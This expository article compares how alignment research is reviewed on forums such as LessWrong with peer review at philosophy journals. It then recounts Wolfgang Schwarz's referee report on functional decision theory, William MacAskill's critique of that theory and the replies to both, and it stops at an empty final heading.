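# AI alignment research, academic philosophy and the problem of insiders reviewing insiders

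## The alignment research community, academic philosophy, and how each reviews work

AI alignment research aims to make AI systems pursue what their designers or users intend. Some of it is engineering, and some is philosophy and mathematics about what it takes for an agent to choose well, how a reasoner should handle uncertainty about logic itself, and whose values a machine ought to follow. Academic philosophers have long studied questions of this kind, yet people outside universities wrote much of the early alignment literature, published it on their own websites and checked it largely among themselves. Philosophers have mostly taken little notice. The two groups also review work differently, and much of the argument about the quality of alignment research is about these review practices.

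### A field that grew up outside universities

Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000. For several years the institute did little technical research. According to Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work now called Coefficient Giving, the staff wrote for the public, tried to influence intellectuals and co-hosted a conference called the Singularity Summit. Open Philanthropy also credits them with writing in depth, as early as 2001, about the "value alignment problem", which is roughly the problem of giving a machine goals that fit human values. It believes very few others paid the problem much attention at the time.

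Yudkowsky, who writes on AI and decision theory, gave the institute a readership. He wrote the Sequences, a long series of essays on how to reason well, and founded the website LessWrong. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* describes LessWrong and an earlier blog, Overcoming Bias, as hubs for discussing rationality, AI safety and risks to human survival. The network of writers and researchers that formed around LessWrong is called the rationalist community.

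In January 2013 the institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI. The immediate reason was that Singularity University had bought the Summit and the institute had agreed to drop "Singularity" from its name. But MIRI (2013) also told its supporters that researchers could feel awkward working somewhere with a narrow or "partisan" name, and it pointed to the bland names of university departments as a model. It had handed its rationality training to a separate organisation and would now do only research. The best-known alignment nonprofit therefore began full-time technical work in 2013, thirteen years after its founding.

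The money came largely from effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to do the most good with given resources. By July 2022, MIRI had received more than $14.7 million from Open Philanthropy, just under $900,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and more than $670,000 from Effective Altruism Funds, according to the entry *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site. Open Philanthropy provided about 90% of the total from those three sources. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety* also lists a $30 million grant from Open Philanthropy to OpenAI in 2017, alongside a $3.75 million grant to MIRI. The investor Jaan Tallinn was also funding a new grants programme in Berkeley that year.

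Open Philanthropy considered MIRI part of the EA community and outside mainstream academia, and thought few people had the background to judge MIRI's research. It therefore commissioned a special review in 2016.

University researchers could also be part of the alignment community, though. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), which the philosopher Nick Bostrom directed, belonged to Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy from 2005 until it closed in 2024, and it shared an office with the Centre for Effective Altruism.

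### How a philosophy journal handles a paper

Authors first remove anything that identifies them from the manuscript, including their name, affiliation, acknowledgements, and phrases such as "as I argued in" before a citation. Journals differ in how far they extend this anonymity. The Philosophical Review's *Submission Guidelines* describe a "triple-blind" system, in which referees never learn who wrote the paper, authors never learn who refereed it, and editors do not learn the author's name until they have made their final decision. The Journal of Philosophy has a similar rule and enforces it by making authors forfeit their submission if they contact any editor other than the managing editor.

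Next, the journal's editorial office screens the paper. At the British Journal for the Philosophy of Science (BJPS), staff check its anonymity and length. The chief editors then each read it independently and discuss it at a fortnightly meeting. They can reject it at that point without sending it to anyone else, which philosophers call a desk rejection. If they pass it on, an associate editor either recommends desk rejection or looks for at least two specialists, called referees, to read the paper and write reports.

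The Australasian Journal of Philosophy asks referees whether a submission achieves its aims, and whether a paper with those aims is important enough for the journal to publish. Referees should recommend rejection if either answer is "no", and request revision if it is "yes, with reservations". Alignment researchers writing for philosophers can therefore have a paper rejected because its argument is bad, or because its argument is sound but about something the referee thinks does not matter.

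At the Journal of the History of Philosophy, a referee chooses among four recommendations: publish as it stands, publish after minor changes, revise and resubmit, or reject for good. "Revise and resubmit" means the paper is not publishable yet, but the editor will look at a reworked version. The referees' reports are advice and the editor makes the decision, although some journals limit that discretion. Philosophers' Imprint, for instance, publishes only papers that at least one external referee has recommended.

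If a journal invites a revision, the author changes the paper and writes a reply to the referees. BJPS allows twelve weeks for major revisions and warns that the new version may go to different referees, who may raise new objections. The process is slow. PJIP (2024), a project that gathers statistics on philosophy journals, found that external review took 95 days on average at the 27 journals with figures. At the 13 journals that reported how often referees accept invitations to review, they accepted only 44%.

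Leading philosophy journals reject most submissions. PJIP reports acceptance rates of 1.5% at *Ethics*, 2.2% at the *Philosophical Review* and 3.3% at *Philosophy and Public Affairs*, compared with an average of 21.1% across fifty journals. The *Journal of Philosophy* accepted 4 of 238 submissions between March and May 2024. Some prestigious journals accept a larger share, such as *BJPS*, which accepted 10% in 2024.

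*Philosophy's Journal Problem Captured in One Number?* (2025), from the philosophy news site Daily Nous, reported that The Journal of Philosophy had received 403 papers in the first half of that year and accepted one of them by 1 July. The figure is misleading, as commenters quickly pointed out, because it leaves out acceptances of papers from earlier years, and 108 of the 403 were still under review. The 192 desk rejections and nine invitations to revise are more informative. Brian Weatherson, an editor of Philosophers' Imprint, commented that The Journal of Philosophy seemed to have accepted about nine in ten of its revised papers the year before, so an invitation to revise there is a good sign. The journal's backlog of accepted papers grew so long that it closed to new submissions in January 2026 and planned to reopen in August.

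These rates affect how much anyone should infer from a rejection. Suppose, for illustration, that a journal accepts one good paper in ten and one weak paper in a hundred. It then rejects 90% of the good papers and 99% of the weak ones, so a weak paper is only 1.1 times as likely as a good one to be rejected. A good paper is ten times as likely as a weak one to be accepted. Rejection by a top journal is, by itself, almost no evidence about the quality of a piece of alignment research. The referee's reasons, where they are public, are much better evidence.

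### How readers check a forum post

Alignment researchers publish in journals and at machine learning conferences, but much of their discussion happens on forums. The main one for technical work is the AI Alignment Forum, which the team behind LessWrong built to replace a smaller site from about 2015. *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum* (Habryka, 2018) marked its launch on 29 October 2018. The developers wrote in their launch FAQ that two decades earlier they might have put their effort into a conference or a journal, but that an online forum now offered "much faster and more comprehensive forms of peer-review".

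Before posting on a forum, an alignment researcher usually shares a draft, often as an online document, with colleagues and friends who know the subject, and thanks them at the end of the post. When the organisers of the Alignment Journal, a planned peer-reviewed venue, announced it online, they thanked three researchers for feedback, two of whom also sit on its advisory board. Nobody hid this, and it is ordinary practice. Philosophers also share drafts, and the BJPS editors' *How to Avoid a Desk Rejection* tells authors that "peers, colleagues, or even just friends" should have read and criticised a paper before it is submitted. In philosophy, however, anonymous refereeing follows, whereas on a forum the author decides which comments to act on and when the piece is ready.

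How a post reaches the AI Alignment Forum depends on whether its author is a member. The forum's 2021 FAQ, *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?*, puts the number of full members at about 50 to 100. They can post without prior review and promote other people's posts from LessWrong to the Alignment Forum. A non-member can post on LessWrong and hope that a member or administrator promotes the piece, or submit it directly and wait a few days for a decision. Working professionally on alignment is not enough for membership; several existing members have to be excited about the candidate's work. At launch, members came from a short list of organisations, including MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind, FHI and Open Philanthropy, and from their collaborators.

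Readers vote on posts, and the votes count toward the author's reputation score, called karma. Every Alignment Forum post also appears on LessWrong, where a wider public can comment. The author can answer comments, correct the text or do nothing. Critics sometimes write a full post in reply.

Reviewing work on a forum has advantages over a journal. Criticism can arrive within hours, and everyone can read it, whereas journals normally keep referee reports private. But nobody has the job of reading any particular post closely. By 2021 the forum had about two thousand posts and nine thousand comments, or four to five comments per post, and a comment may be anything from a line of thanks to a refutation. The rule of thumb for contributions is also loose, since any thought worth raising with a colleague in the lab is welcome. A high score can therefore mean that specialists checked an argument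 step by step, or that many people enjoyed it. The Alignment Journal's organisers, who have an interest in promoting their own venue, say that forums avoid the delays of journals but provide less "quality certification and institutional legitimacy", and that attention on forums follows trends and hype.

### Four ties that make a reviewer an insider

People who complain that alignment researchers review each other often treat several different complaints as one. A reviewer can be close to an author in at least four ways, each of which creates a different risk.

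Bias from shared belief is the hardest kind to police, because the reviewer may have no personal stake and hiding names does not help. A reviewer who already thinks that advanced AI threatens human survival may test every step of an argument except the premise that an outsider would question first. Philosophy has its own version of the problem. Under the Daily Nous post, an anonymous commenter claimed that referees had treated his "right-wing coded" papers far more harshly than his earlier left-leaning ones, though this is one author's impression and proves little.

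If Open Philanthropy funds both the author's organisation and the reviewer's, a reviewer who publishes a harsh review could lose goodwill with the people who decide on the next grant. The review could also damage a project that the reviewer's own funder has backed. Disclosing the shared funder lets readers take this into account, and anonymity gives the reviewer some protection, as long as the funder cannot guess who wrote the review.

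When a reviewer and an author share an employer, the pressure comes from colleagues and managers. Academic philosophers face this too. In Daily Nous' *Guarding the Guardians (or Editors)*, the philosopher Jonathan Jenkins Ichikawa recounts that the editor handling his paper at a journal with anonymous review became his colleague during the process, and that they discussed the revisions and the acceptance by email and in person. Journals have rules for such cases. Philosophy of Science's *Journal policies* allows appeals based on evidence that an undisclosed conflict of interest may have swayed a referee or editor, and an editor-in-chief with a possible conflict hands the appeal to someone without one.

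The last tie is friendship, including the bond between co-authors. When Open Philanthropy reviewed MIRI, it asked for recent papers partly because one of its advisers, Paul Christiano, might have collaborated on older ones. Friends may soften their criticism, but they may also be the only people willing to spend a week on a difficult draft.

Personal ties and shared beliefs do not always go together. A reviewer can belong to the same movement as an author and still reject the author's theory, or work for a rival organisation and share all the author's assumptions. Anonymous refereeing was designed to deal with personal ties. It does so tolerably, though less well in a field of a hundred people who recognise each other's ideas, and it does almost nothing about shared beliefs.

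### Gertler's question

Aaron Gertler (2020) wrote on the EA Forum, in *What are examples of EA work being reviewed by non-EA researchers?*, that he had seen people claim that scholars in the relevant fields did not take EA research seriously. He feared that he was "living in a bubble" where strong criticism never reached him. He asked for examples of respected scholars who had reviewed EA work that had not gone through ordinary peer review, and had either praised it or found it lacking. The question was also practical, because his job involved deciding which new research to share and how widely.

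He counted a scholar as "respected" if they stood high in their own field and EAs who cared about that field thought reasonably well of them. The second condition makes sense for someone who wants useful criticism, but it also lets insiders choose which outsiders count, and a scholar who dismisses the whole enterprise might never qualify.

Gertler said a blog post by the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz was exactly what he was looking for. Schwarz had refereed a MIRI paper on decision theory for a journal, recommended major revisions, and later made his report public. The same respondent pointed to a critique of the same theory by William MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher and a founder of effective altruism. Gertler accepted it with a reservation. He had hoped to avoid "EA people reviewing other EA people", but MacAskill wrote as a philosopher and showed no sign of going easy. Another commenter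 added that The Journal of Philosophy had since accepted a related paper, which is some evidence of its quality given the journal's low acceptance rate.

Another answer was an exchange outside AI, in which a World Bank economist criticised the methods of GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and GiveWell replied. One respondent suggested a Facebook argument about AI safety among famous AI researchers, but conceded that it was probably too informal.

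Markus Anderljung, of the Centre for the Governance of AI, then part of FHI, wrote that most of its research involved someone from outside the EA community, and that staff also sought comments from academics they knew. He admitted that this produced "a bit of a selection effect". A staff member at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk replied that its policy submissions rested on peer-reviewed work. He added that government officials had praised the submissions in confidential testimony, which he could not share.

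Josh Jacobson's answer, which also raised confidentiality, best explains why the list was so short. He wrote that experts give many of their assessments informally and off the record, because writing them up takes effort and can hurt a reputation. He had discussed EA work with at least four prominent economists and published none of what they said. He believed at least two of them had studied some significant part of the work thoroughly. Gertler asked for a rough tally, even just how many were favourable, but the thread contains no reply. If Jacobson is right, the published reviews are a small and unrepresentative sample of what outsiders think. Nobody can say which way the sample is biased, since scholars with a low opinion of the work may see no point in writing it down and those with a high opinion may not want the association.

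Some of the evidence was public but hard to find. Two months later Gertler (2020), in *External evaluation of GiveWell's research*, reposted a 2013 GiveWell article and said he had not realised how much effort GiveWell had once put into hiring people to evaluate its research. He had looked for outside reviews of GiveWell by name, but his thread had not turned up these evaluations.

A handful of volunteered examples cannot settle whether EA or alignment research is good, but they raise three questions that better evidence might answer. Why does alignment research have so little influence on academic philosophers, even when they read it? Is review by insiders unreliable, and if so, which of their ties make it unreliable? What do outside reviewers find that well-informed insiders would have missed?

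## A referee's account of why a journal rejected functional decision theory

The referee report that Gertler welcomed was on a paper defending functional decision theory (FDT), an account of how an agent should choose when others can predict its choices. Wolfgang Schwarz, who works on decision theory, wrote it for a journal he does not name. In *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), he published parts of the report to explain why FDT has a hard time gaining traction in academic philosophy. He also explained why he thinks the theory is wrong, which he called a separate point. Readers need to know some decision theory to follow either explanation.

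### Newcomb's problem

Yudkowsky and Soares had put a version of their paper online. That version, *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), presents FDT as a rival to the two standard views, causal decision theory (CDT) and evidential decision theory (EDT). Followers of all three choose the act with the highest expected utility. For each act, they multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability if the agent performs the act, and add up the results. They disagree about what "if the agent performs the act" means, and Newcomb's problem, a puzzle that Robert Nozick published in 1969, brings out the disagreement.

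An agent stands in front of two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes ("two-boxing") or only box B ("one-boxing"). A predictor who is right 99% of the time has already filled box B if she predicted one-boxing and left it empty if she predicted two-boxing.

An EDT agent treats her own act as evidence about what is in box B, so she takes one box. If she one-boxes, box B is 99% likely to be full, so she expects 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. If she two-boxes, she expects 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000.

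A CDT agent considers only what her act will cause. The money is already in place, so the probability *p* that box B is full is the same whatever she does. One-boxing is worth *p* × $1,000,000 and two-boxing is worth *p* × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Two-boxing is $1,000 better for every value of *p*, so she takes both boxes. The predictor has usually predicted this and left box B empty.

An FDT agent thinks of her decision as the output of a mathematical function, her decision procedure. The predictor made her prediction by modelling that procedure. The agent and the model are like two calculators on opposite sides of the world doing the same sum. If both work, they give the same answer, though neither affects the other. So when the agent considers two-boxing, she supposes that her procedure also outputs "two-box" in the predictor's model, and that box B is therefore probably empty. She calculates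 the same expected payoffs as the EDT agent, $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing, and she one-boxes.

In symbols, with E(*V* | …) for the expected value given what follows the bar, each agent chooses the act *a* that maximises:

- EDT: E(*V* | act = *a*)
- CDT: E(*V* | do(act = *a*))
- FDT: E(*V* | do(FDT(*P*, *G*) = *a*))

The *do* operator, introduced by the computer scientist Judea Pearl, sets a variable to a chosen value and recalculates only what depends on it. *P* stands for the agent's beliefs and *G* for a map of what depends on what. A CDT agent sets her physical act, while an FDT agent sets the output of her decision procedure, and her map has an arrow from that output to the prediction.

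EDT and FDT differ when an act is correlated with something that does not model the agent. Suppose a lesion makes people love smoking and also gives them cancer, while smoking itself does no harm. On the standard formulation, an EDT agent refrains because smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion. CDT and FDT agents smoke because their decision does not affect whether they have it. The theories also differ over two variants that recur in the dispute. One is a Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, where the agent can see that both are full. The other is a prisoner's dilemma between twins who reason identically, where each gains a little by defecting whatever the other does, but both do far better if both cooperate than if both defect.

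| Case | EDT | CDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | one box | both boxes | one box |
| Transparent boxes, both full | both boxes | both boxes | one box |
| Smoking lesion | refrain | smoke | smoke |
| Prisoner's dilemma with a twin | cooperate | defect | cooperate |
| Blackmail by a very good predictor | pay | pay | refuse |

### Blackmail and two ways of keeping score

The blackmail case shows most clearly what the two sides disagree about. Suppose a blackmailer can ruin someone, at a cost of *R* to the victim, and demands a payment *d* to keep quiet. She makes the threat only if she predicts that the victim will pay, and her prediction is wrong with probability *e*. People who are disposed to pay receive the threat with probability 1 − *e*, so they lose (1 − *e*)*d* on average. People who are disposed to refuse receive it only when she makes a mistake, but then they lose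 everything, so their average loss is *eR*. Refusing has the lower expected loss only if

*eR* < (1 − *e*)*d*.

Suppose the payment is $1,000, ruin costs $100,000 and the error rate is one in a thousand. Of a thousand agents who would pay, 999 are threatened and pay $1,000 each, an average loss of $999 across the group. Of a thousand who would refuse, one is threatened and ruined, an average loss of $100. An FDT agent compares these averages and refuses, even after she has received the blackmailer's letter.

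Among people who have received a letter, those who pay lose $1,000 and those who refuse lose $100,000, so anyone who has already received one does better by paying.

Both sets of figures are correct. Yudkowsky and Soares count how well an agent does across the whole set-up, including how often she gets into trouble, while their critics count how well she does from her current situation. Newcomb's problem has the same structure. One-boxers are far richer on average, but a person facing the boxes gets $1,000 more by taking both, whatever is in box B.

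### Schwarz's objections to the theory

Schwarz imagines a blackmailer who wants just $1 and is extremely reliable but not infallible. He writes that of course you should pay, and he calls FDT's advice to refuse "insane". He thinks it is irrelevant that you probably wouldn't have been blackmailed if you were someone who refuses, because you can no longer choose to avoid the blackmail. He admits that this is "not much of an objection", since neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises.

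He does accept that it makes sense to ask which decision rule an engineer should build into an agent to get the most utility over its lifetime. But the answer depends on the agent's surroundings. If somebody punishes users of FDT, the engineer should build in a different rule.

He also describes a case where he argues that FDT agents do badly without anybody punishing them. A man is deciding whether to have children. He knows that having them would make him miserable, and he has reason to think that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, he would probably not exist, and he would rather exist miserably than not at all. So an FDT agent in his position has children and is miserable, while a CDT agent stays childless and happy.

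Schwarz also thinks we can explain the appeal of refusing blackmail without a new theory. If a CDT agent is so proud that he would rather ruin both himself and the blackmailer than submit, refusing is rational for him. The twins will likewise cooperate if they have some concern for each other's prison sentences. Evolution may have given people such motives. This explains why refusers might prosper, but it changes the question, because the puzzle specified what the agent cares about.

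None of this was his reason for withholding acceptance. He says he is rarely convinced by arguments in papers that journals do publish.

### What he found wrong with the paper

Schwarz recommended that the editors accept a resubmission after major revisions. Yudkowsky and Soares had already revised the paper once, and serious problems remained. The editors rejected it, and Schwarz thought their decision was understandable. He still believed the paper could probably have been published after a few more rounds.

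The referee judges a philosophy paper by whether it makes a significant point, is clearly written, is correctly placed in the existing literature, and supports its main claims with coherent arguments. The manuscript made a significant point, but in his view it failed the other three tests, and he published six complaints to show why.

He began with an ambiguity in the theory. In much of the manuscript, he reports, the authors seemed to ask what would happen if the agent took one box, but elsewhere they asked what would happen if FDT recommended taking one box. The answers can differ. If the right-hand box is visibly empty and you take only that box, you get nothing, at least on the natural reading of the English. If FDT had recommended one-boxing, the predictor would probably have filled it. He advised the authors to drop the claims about acts, state the theory in terms of FDT's recommendations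 throughout, and revise a list of passages to fit.

His next and deeper complaint is that Yudkowsky and Soares do not say how to work out what would be true if an agent's decision procedure gave a different output. An FDT agent must suppose that it does in order to weigh the option she does not take. But the procedure's output for a given input is a mathematical fact, so this is like supposing that 6,288 + 1,048 is something other than 7,336. Philosophers call a conditional with an impossible "if" clause a counterpossible.

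Schwarz gave three reasons to doubt that this is a detail to fill in later. First, when mathematicians suppose something impossible, usually to refute it, they accept whatever follows, including contradictions. If an agent supposed in this way that FDT recommended two boxes, she could conclude that box B was empty, that it was full, and that it contained a round square, since everything follows from a contradiction. She could no longer compare her options. Second, he doubted that her beliefs would still be probabilities in the ordinary sense, because she would have to stay certain of basic arithmetic while giving no credence to something it entails. Third, philosophers have decent accounts of supposing that a particular event had gone differently at a particular time, but not of supposing that a general rule had different outputs everywhere. If FDT had given another answer in this problem,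 would it still have given the same answers in other problems? If not, an agent might choose an act because of its advantages in a quite different situation.

Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that the lack of a satisfactory account of counterpossibles is FDT's main drawback relative to CDT, and they simply assume that the agent already has a correct map of what depends on her procedure's output. They consider the difficulty technical rather than philosophical, and point out that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false. But the comparison is limited, because a mathematician does not know whether the conjecture is false, whereas an FDT agent in Newcomb's problem is nearly certain that she will one-box and must still suppose that her procedure outputs two-boxing. Defenders can reply that causal decision theorists also start from a map, of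 causes and effects. However, there are detailed methods for drawing a causal map from observation, and Yudkowsky and Soares grant that nobody has an equivalent for theirs.

The complaint about James Joyce's representation theorem follows from this. A representation theorem shows that if an agent's preferences and beliefs obey certain rules, she acts as though she were maximising expected utility. Decision theorists value such theorems because they support a theory with general principles rather than intuitions about single cases. Joyce proved one that covers both causal and evidential decision theory. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that it also covers FDT, because FDT differs from CDT only in what the agent supposes when she considers an act, and the theorem leaves that open.

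Schwarz answered that the theorem leaves open how an agent supposes an act, but only within limits. The supposition must leave her with coherent probabilities, and he had already argued that FDT's suppositions do not. It must also be true under the supposition that she performs the act. The second condition fails in the blackmail case. Under the supposition that FDT recommends refusing, the blackmailer probably never writes, so the agent never refuses anybody. Schwarz did not require a representation theorem for publication, but he objected to claiming one that apparently did not apply.

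Schwarz also thought the paper should have discussed two similar earlier proposals and explained how FDT differs from them. One is in David Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement*. The other is in Justin Fisher's "Disposition-Based Decision Theory", which has agents choose the acts that successful agents are disposed to choose. Cases like blackmail and the twins' dilemma motivated both. Without a comparison, a reader cannot tell which parts of FDT are new or whether known objections to the older theories also apply to it.

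The online paper does slightly better on this point. Yudkowsky and Soares list a 1994 article by Gauthier among several works with similar ideas, but the list gets only one sentence and leaves out Fisher. Schwarz seems to have read a different version, because a sentence he quotes about "fair" problems is worded differently online. So outsiders can't tell whether Yudkowsky and Soares added Gauthier because of his report, or whether the citation was already there and he thought it wasn't enough.

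Yudkowsky and Soares often write that FDT agents "win" or outperform others, but they limit the claim to fair problems, in which the outcome depends only on the agent's behaviour in the dilemma at hand. Schwarz replied that a causal decision theorist will call Newcomb's problem itself unfair, because the payoff also depends on what is already in the box, which the agent cannot control. He could vaguely see a reading, tailored to FDT, on which FDT agents do better in many fair problems.

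His last complaint was that the authors' criticisms of CDT and EDT were largely unoriginal, superficial or mistaken. The authors relied on well-known cases in which CDT or EDT supposedly goes wrong, although defenders of each theory have long argued that it does not. They also mentioned only Pearl's version of CDT, which the referee considers sketchy, and ignored nearly all the detailed versions.

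### Whether it mattered that the authors were outsiders

Schwarz says the paper failed mainly because it was much less clear and accurate than it could have been, not because its authors were outsiders. The online version partly supports this. In the abstract, its authors list doing better than EDT in the smoking lesion problem among FDT's achievements, but twenty pages later they conclude that the problem is "badly confused" and that philosophers should abandon it. They value one-boxing at $999,000 in one passage and, correctly, at $990,000 in another. They write that an FDT agent would pay a blackmailer who errs 0.011% of the time, but by their own figures she should pay only if the error rate is above 0.1%. The numerical slips are small and damage no argument, but a referee would notice them.

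Schwarz, however, was not a neutral reader. He had "always struggled" with Yudkowsky's writing on decision theory, and he is a convinced causal decision theorist who knows of no case in which CDT, properly spelled out, gives a verdict he would call problematic. Opposing beliefs can make an outsider too harsh, just as shared beliefs can make an insider too lenient. But a referee who wanted to keep the theory out of print could have recommended rejection. Schwarz asked for revisions, explained how to make them, and praised Yudkowsky's other work.

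Being outsiders may also have hurt the authors indirectly. A doctoral student in decision theory would probably have heard of Gauthier and Fisher from a supervisor, and colleagues might have caught the trouble with Joyce's theorem before the paper went to a journal. A paper written without that help can have more faults even if nobody is prejudiced against outsiders. This explanation fits Schwarz's complaints well and is compatible with everything he says about the decision.

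His report is good evidence about one manuscript. It identifies faults that other people can check, and it shows that at least one qualified opponent of FDT would have approved a corrected version. It cannot show how the editors weighed his advice, what any other referee wrote, or whether a professor with the same manuscript would have been given another round of revision. It also cannot explain why most decision theorists ignore FDT, since most of them never refereed the paper. To find out whether journals treat outsiders worse, we would need many reports on comparable papers, or on the same paper submitted under different names.

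### Replies from LessWrong

The defenders of FDT who commented under Schwarz's post hardly touched his complaints about the manuscript. They went after his counterexamples.

One argued that those cases are impossible. If the blackmailer predicts perfectly, an FDT agent never receives a threat, so she can never refuse one and suffer for it. If the blackmailer sometimes errs, the situation is possible but rare, and FDT agents still do better overall. Schwarz answered that he had meant fallible predictors all along, and he agreed that purely selfish FDT agents often do better on average across a population, but he thought this was the wrong test. He suggested that a somewhat better test is how well a theory does across a wide range of decision problems, however the agent came to face them, though he conceded that he could not prove it.

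Another reader pointed Schwarz to a reply by the pseudonymous dxu that LessWrong users regarded highly. dxu argued that a person who receives a threat cannot assume she is real. She may be a hypothetical version of herself whom the blackmailer is considering, and her decision determines which she is. Schwarz responded that he was sure he was the real version of himself and that nothing he could do would make him hypothetical. He roughly saw the point, but found no argument that it matters to rational choice.

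In October 2022 a commenter named James accused Schwarz of major mistakes. James wrote that FDT agents do pay a fallible blackmailer if the demand is small enough. By the inequality above, an FDT agent with $100,000 at stake refuses a demand of $1 only if the blackmailer errs less than about once in 100,000 predictions. At one error in a thousand, she pays. Schwarz had specified an extremely reliable blackmailer, so his example still holds, but FDT is less rigid than his description suggested. James also proposed treating thought experiments like software tests, which a theory passes if its strategy gets the highest score. Schwarz replied that someone still has to decide what counts as the score. He added that "hubris" among FDT's defenders was another reason academics had not taken it up, and gave James's comment as an example.

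He also made concessions. That November a commenter described a plane whose three identical autopilots vote on each command. Schwarz replaced them with three human pilots who work from the same data and vote on whether to continue or divert. Each pilot's vote matters only if the other two disagree. Disagreement would suggest that something is wrong, and then it would be best to divert. So a CDT pilot seems to have reason to vote for diverting, and if all three reason this way, they divert a plane that has nothing wrong with it. Intuitively they should continue, as EDT pilots would. Schwarz found this perplexing, and noted that such a case would be relatively easy to set up in reality.

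Schwarz later devised another case against FDT, "Newcomb's Revenge", which he describes in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*. A demon puts a million dollars in the opaque box only for people who would take both boxes in the original Newcomb's problem. Everyone takes both boxes this time, so people who would two-box in the original leave with $1,001,000 and those who would one-box leave with $1,000. Schwarz sees no reason to call this less fair than the original, since each demon rewards a disposition.

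Yudkowsky and Soares had considered almost exactly this case in 2017. They excluded it as unfair because it punishes agents for what they would do in a different problem, and they observed that this can happen to agents following any theory. The distinction makes sense, but they admitted that they could not define fairness precisely. A commenter gave a more practical defence, arguing that people constantly decide whether to trust each other by judging character, which resembles Newcomb's problem, while almost nobody meets a vengeful demon. Schwarz wondered whether such everyday cases still favour FDT once we allow that people care about integrity, reputation and one another.

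### A defence of FDT that a leading journal accepted

The Journal of Philosophy, which accepts very few submissions, published a defence of the same theory in May 2020. Levinstein and Soares (2020), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, present new counterexamples to CDT and EDT and argue that FDT solves them. They still claim that FDT agents outperform CDT and EDT agents when accurate predictors are around.

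The title alludes to an old story about a man who meets Death in Damascus and flees to Aleppo, where Death was expecting him. Yudkowsky and Soares also use it against CDT. Suppose survival is worth $1,000,000, fleeing costs $1,000, and Death has perfectly predicted where the agent will be. An FDT agent stays, since she will die either way and staying saves the money. A CDT agent treats Death's location as independent of her choice, so whenever she expects to take one option, she prefers the other. If she settles where the two options look equally good, she believes Death is 50.05% likely to be in Damascus and values each option as if it gave her about an even chance of surviving. If she is then offered a truly random coin for $1, which really would give her an even chance, she declines because by her calculation it adds nothing. Decision theorists already knew the story and had raised similar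 worries, but the coin makes CDT look bad by a standard its defenders may find hard to dismiss.

The accepted paper differed from the rejected one in several ways, and with only two papers nobody can say which difference mattered. Levinstein is an academic philosopher, and he could have supplied the knowledge of the literature that Schwarz found lacking in the rejected paper. Levinstein and Soares also lead their abstract with new counterexamples, which would interest a referee who didn't care about FDT. But the referees were probably different, the journal may have been too, and Soares had had more time to learn from criticism.

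The acceptance rules out the explanation that academic philosophy refuses to publish work defending FDT. A very selective journal accepted a defence of the theory co-written by someone from MIRI. Because the journal reviews papers anonymously, the philosophers who accepted it may not have known who wrote it, though anyone familiar with the debate could have guessed. Publication is little evidence that FDT is true, since journals regularly publish incompatible theories.

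### MacAskill's critique

The harshest assessment came from MacAskill, who had ties to both rationalists and academics. His criticism deserves more weight because those ties would incline him to be kind. He wrote *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019) after Carl Shulman suggested it as a quick way to understand why the two groups disagree about FDT. MacAskill apologised for being sloppier than in a philosophy paper, said he was not much of a decision theorist, and meant the post as a sign of respect. He concluded that the theory had deep problems and little in its favour.

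His best-known case is Bomb. You must take one of two open boxes. The left one contains a bomb that will burn you slowly to death if you take it, and the right one is empty but costs $100 to take. A predictor, now long dead, put the bomb in the left box only if she predicted that you would take the right one. She left a note saying she had predicted that, and she is wrong only once in a trillion trillion cases. You are the last person in the universe, so your choice sets no example. An FDT agent takes the left box, even though the bomb is in it.

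Bomb is the blackmail problem with more extreme numbers. People disposed to go right almost always lose $100, and people disposed to go left almost never lose anything, so going left is better on average unless burning to death is worse than losing about 10²⁶ dollars. MacAskill thinks this reasoning violates a basic constraint he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, which is that if you know exactly what each option will give you, you should take the one that gives you most.

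A MIRI employee who had edited *Cheating Death in Damascus* replied with a bet. A good predictor offers you two dollars to one on a fair coin, but pays out only if she predicts that you would pay up after losing. Under Guaranteed Payoffs, you should keep your dollar if you lose, since paying gains you nothing. But the predictor would foresee this and not pay you if you won, so you would give up a bet worth an average of 50 cents for each dollar staked. Abram Demski, another defender, compared a person facing the bomb to a gambler who made an excellent bet and then had terrible luck. Both replies assume that we should judge the agent by the odds before the predictor acted, which MacAskill denies.

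His other objections do not depend on that choice. A predictor might not model your reasoning at all, but just know that Scots tend to one-box and the English tend to two-box. Such a prediction does not seem to depend on your decision procedure, so an FDT agent apparently takes both boxes. MacAskill thought this undercut the intuition meant to motivate the theory. Several commenters were happy to accept the result, reasoning that one-boxing gains you nothing if the predictor looks only at your nationality.

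He also asked what makes two physical processes run the same procedure. A foreign calculator might show a minus sign wherever ours shows none, and none wherever ours shows one. It computes something different if the sign means what it means here, but the same thing in different notation if foreigners read the sign the other way round. MacAskill believes no further fact settles which it computes, and so no fact settles whether a predictor ran your procedure. One commenter answered that the two calculators are equivalent in every respect that matters to the problem. Demski accepted that MacAskill's objection was a big challenge, but said anyone who explains consciousness in terms of computation needs an answer to it too.

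MacAskill and Schwarz both criticized FDT for leaving the class of fair problems and the counterpossibles undefined. MacAskill had read Schwarz's post, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had worked separately. Demski's concessions may be more telling, since he was defending FDT. He thought that Yudkowsky and Soares had "dropped the ball" by not giving a simple setting in which fairness has an exact definition. He also thought the problem of counterpossibles would seem damning if some other theory could avoid it, though he doubted that any could. He pointed to updateless decision theory for a clearer standard. On that related view, an agent follows the plan that looked best before she observed anything. Under that standard, "FDT gets the most utility" has a definite meaning, at least for a single agent in a well-specified game.

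### Two answers or two questions

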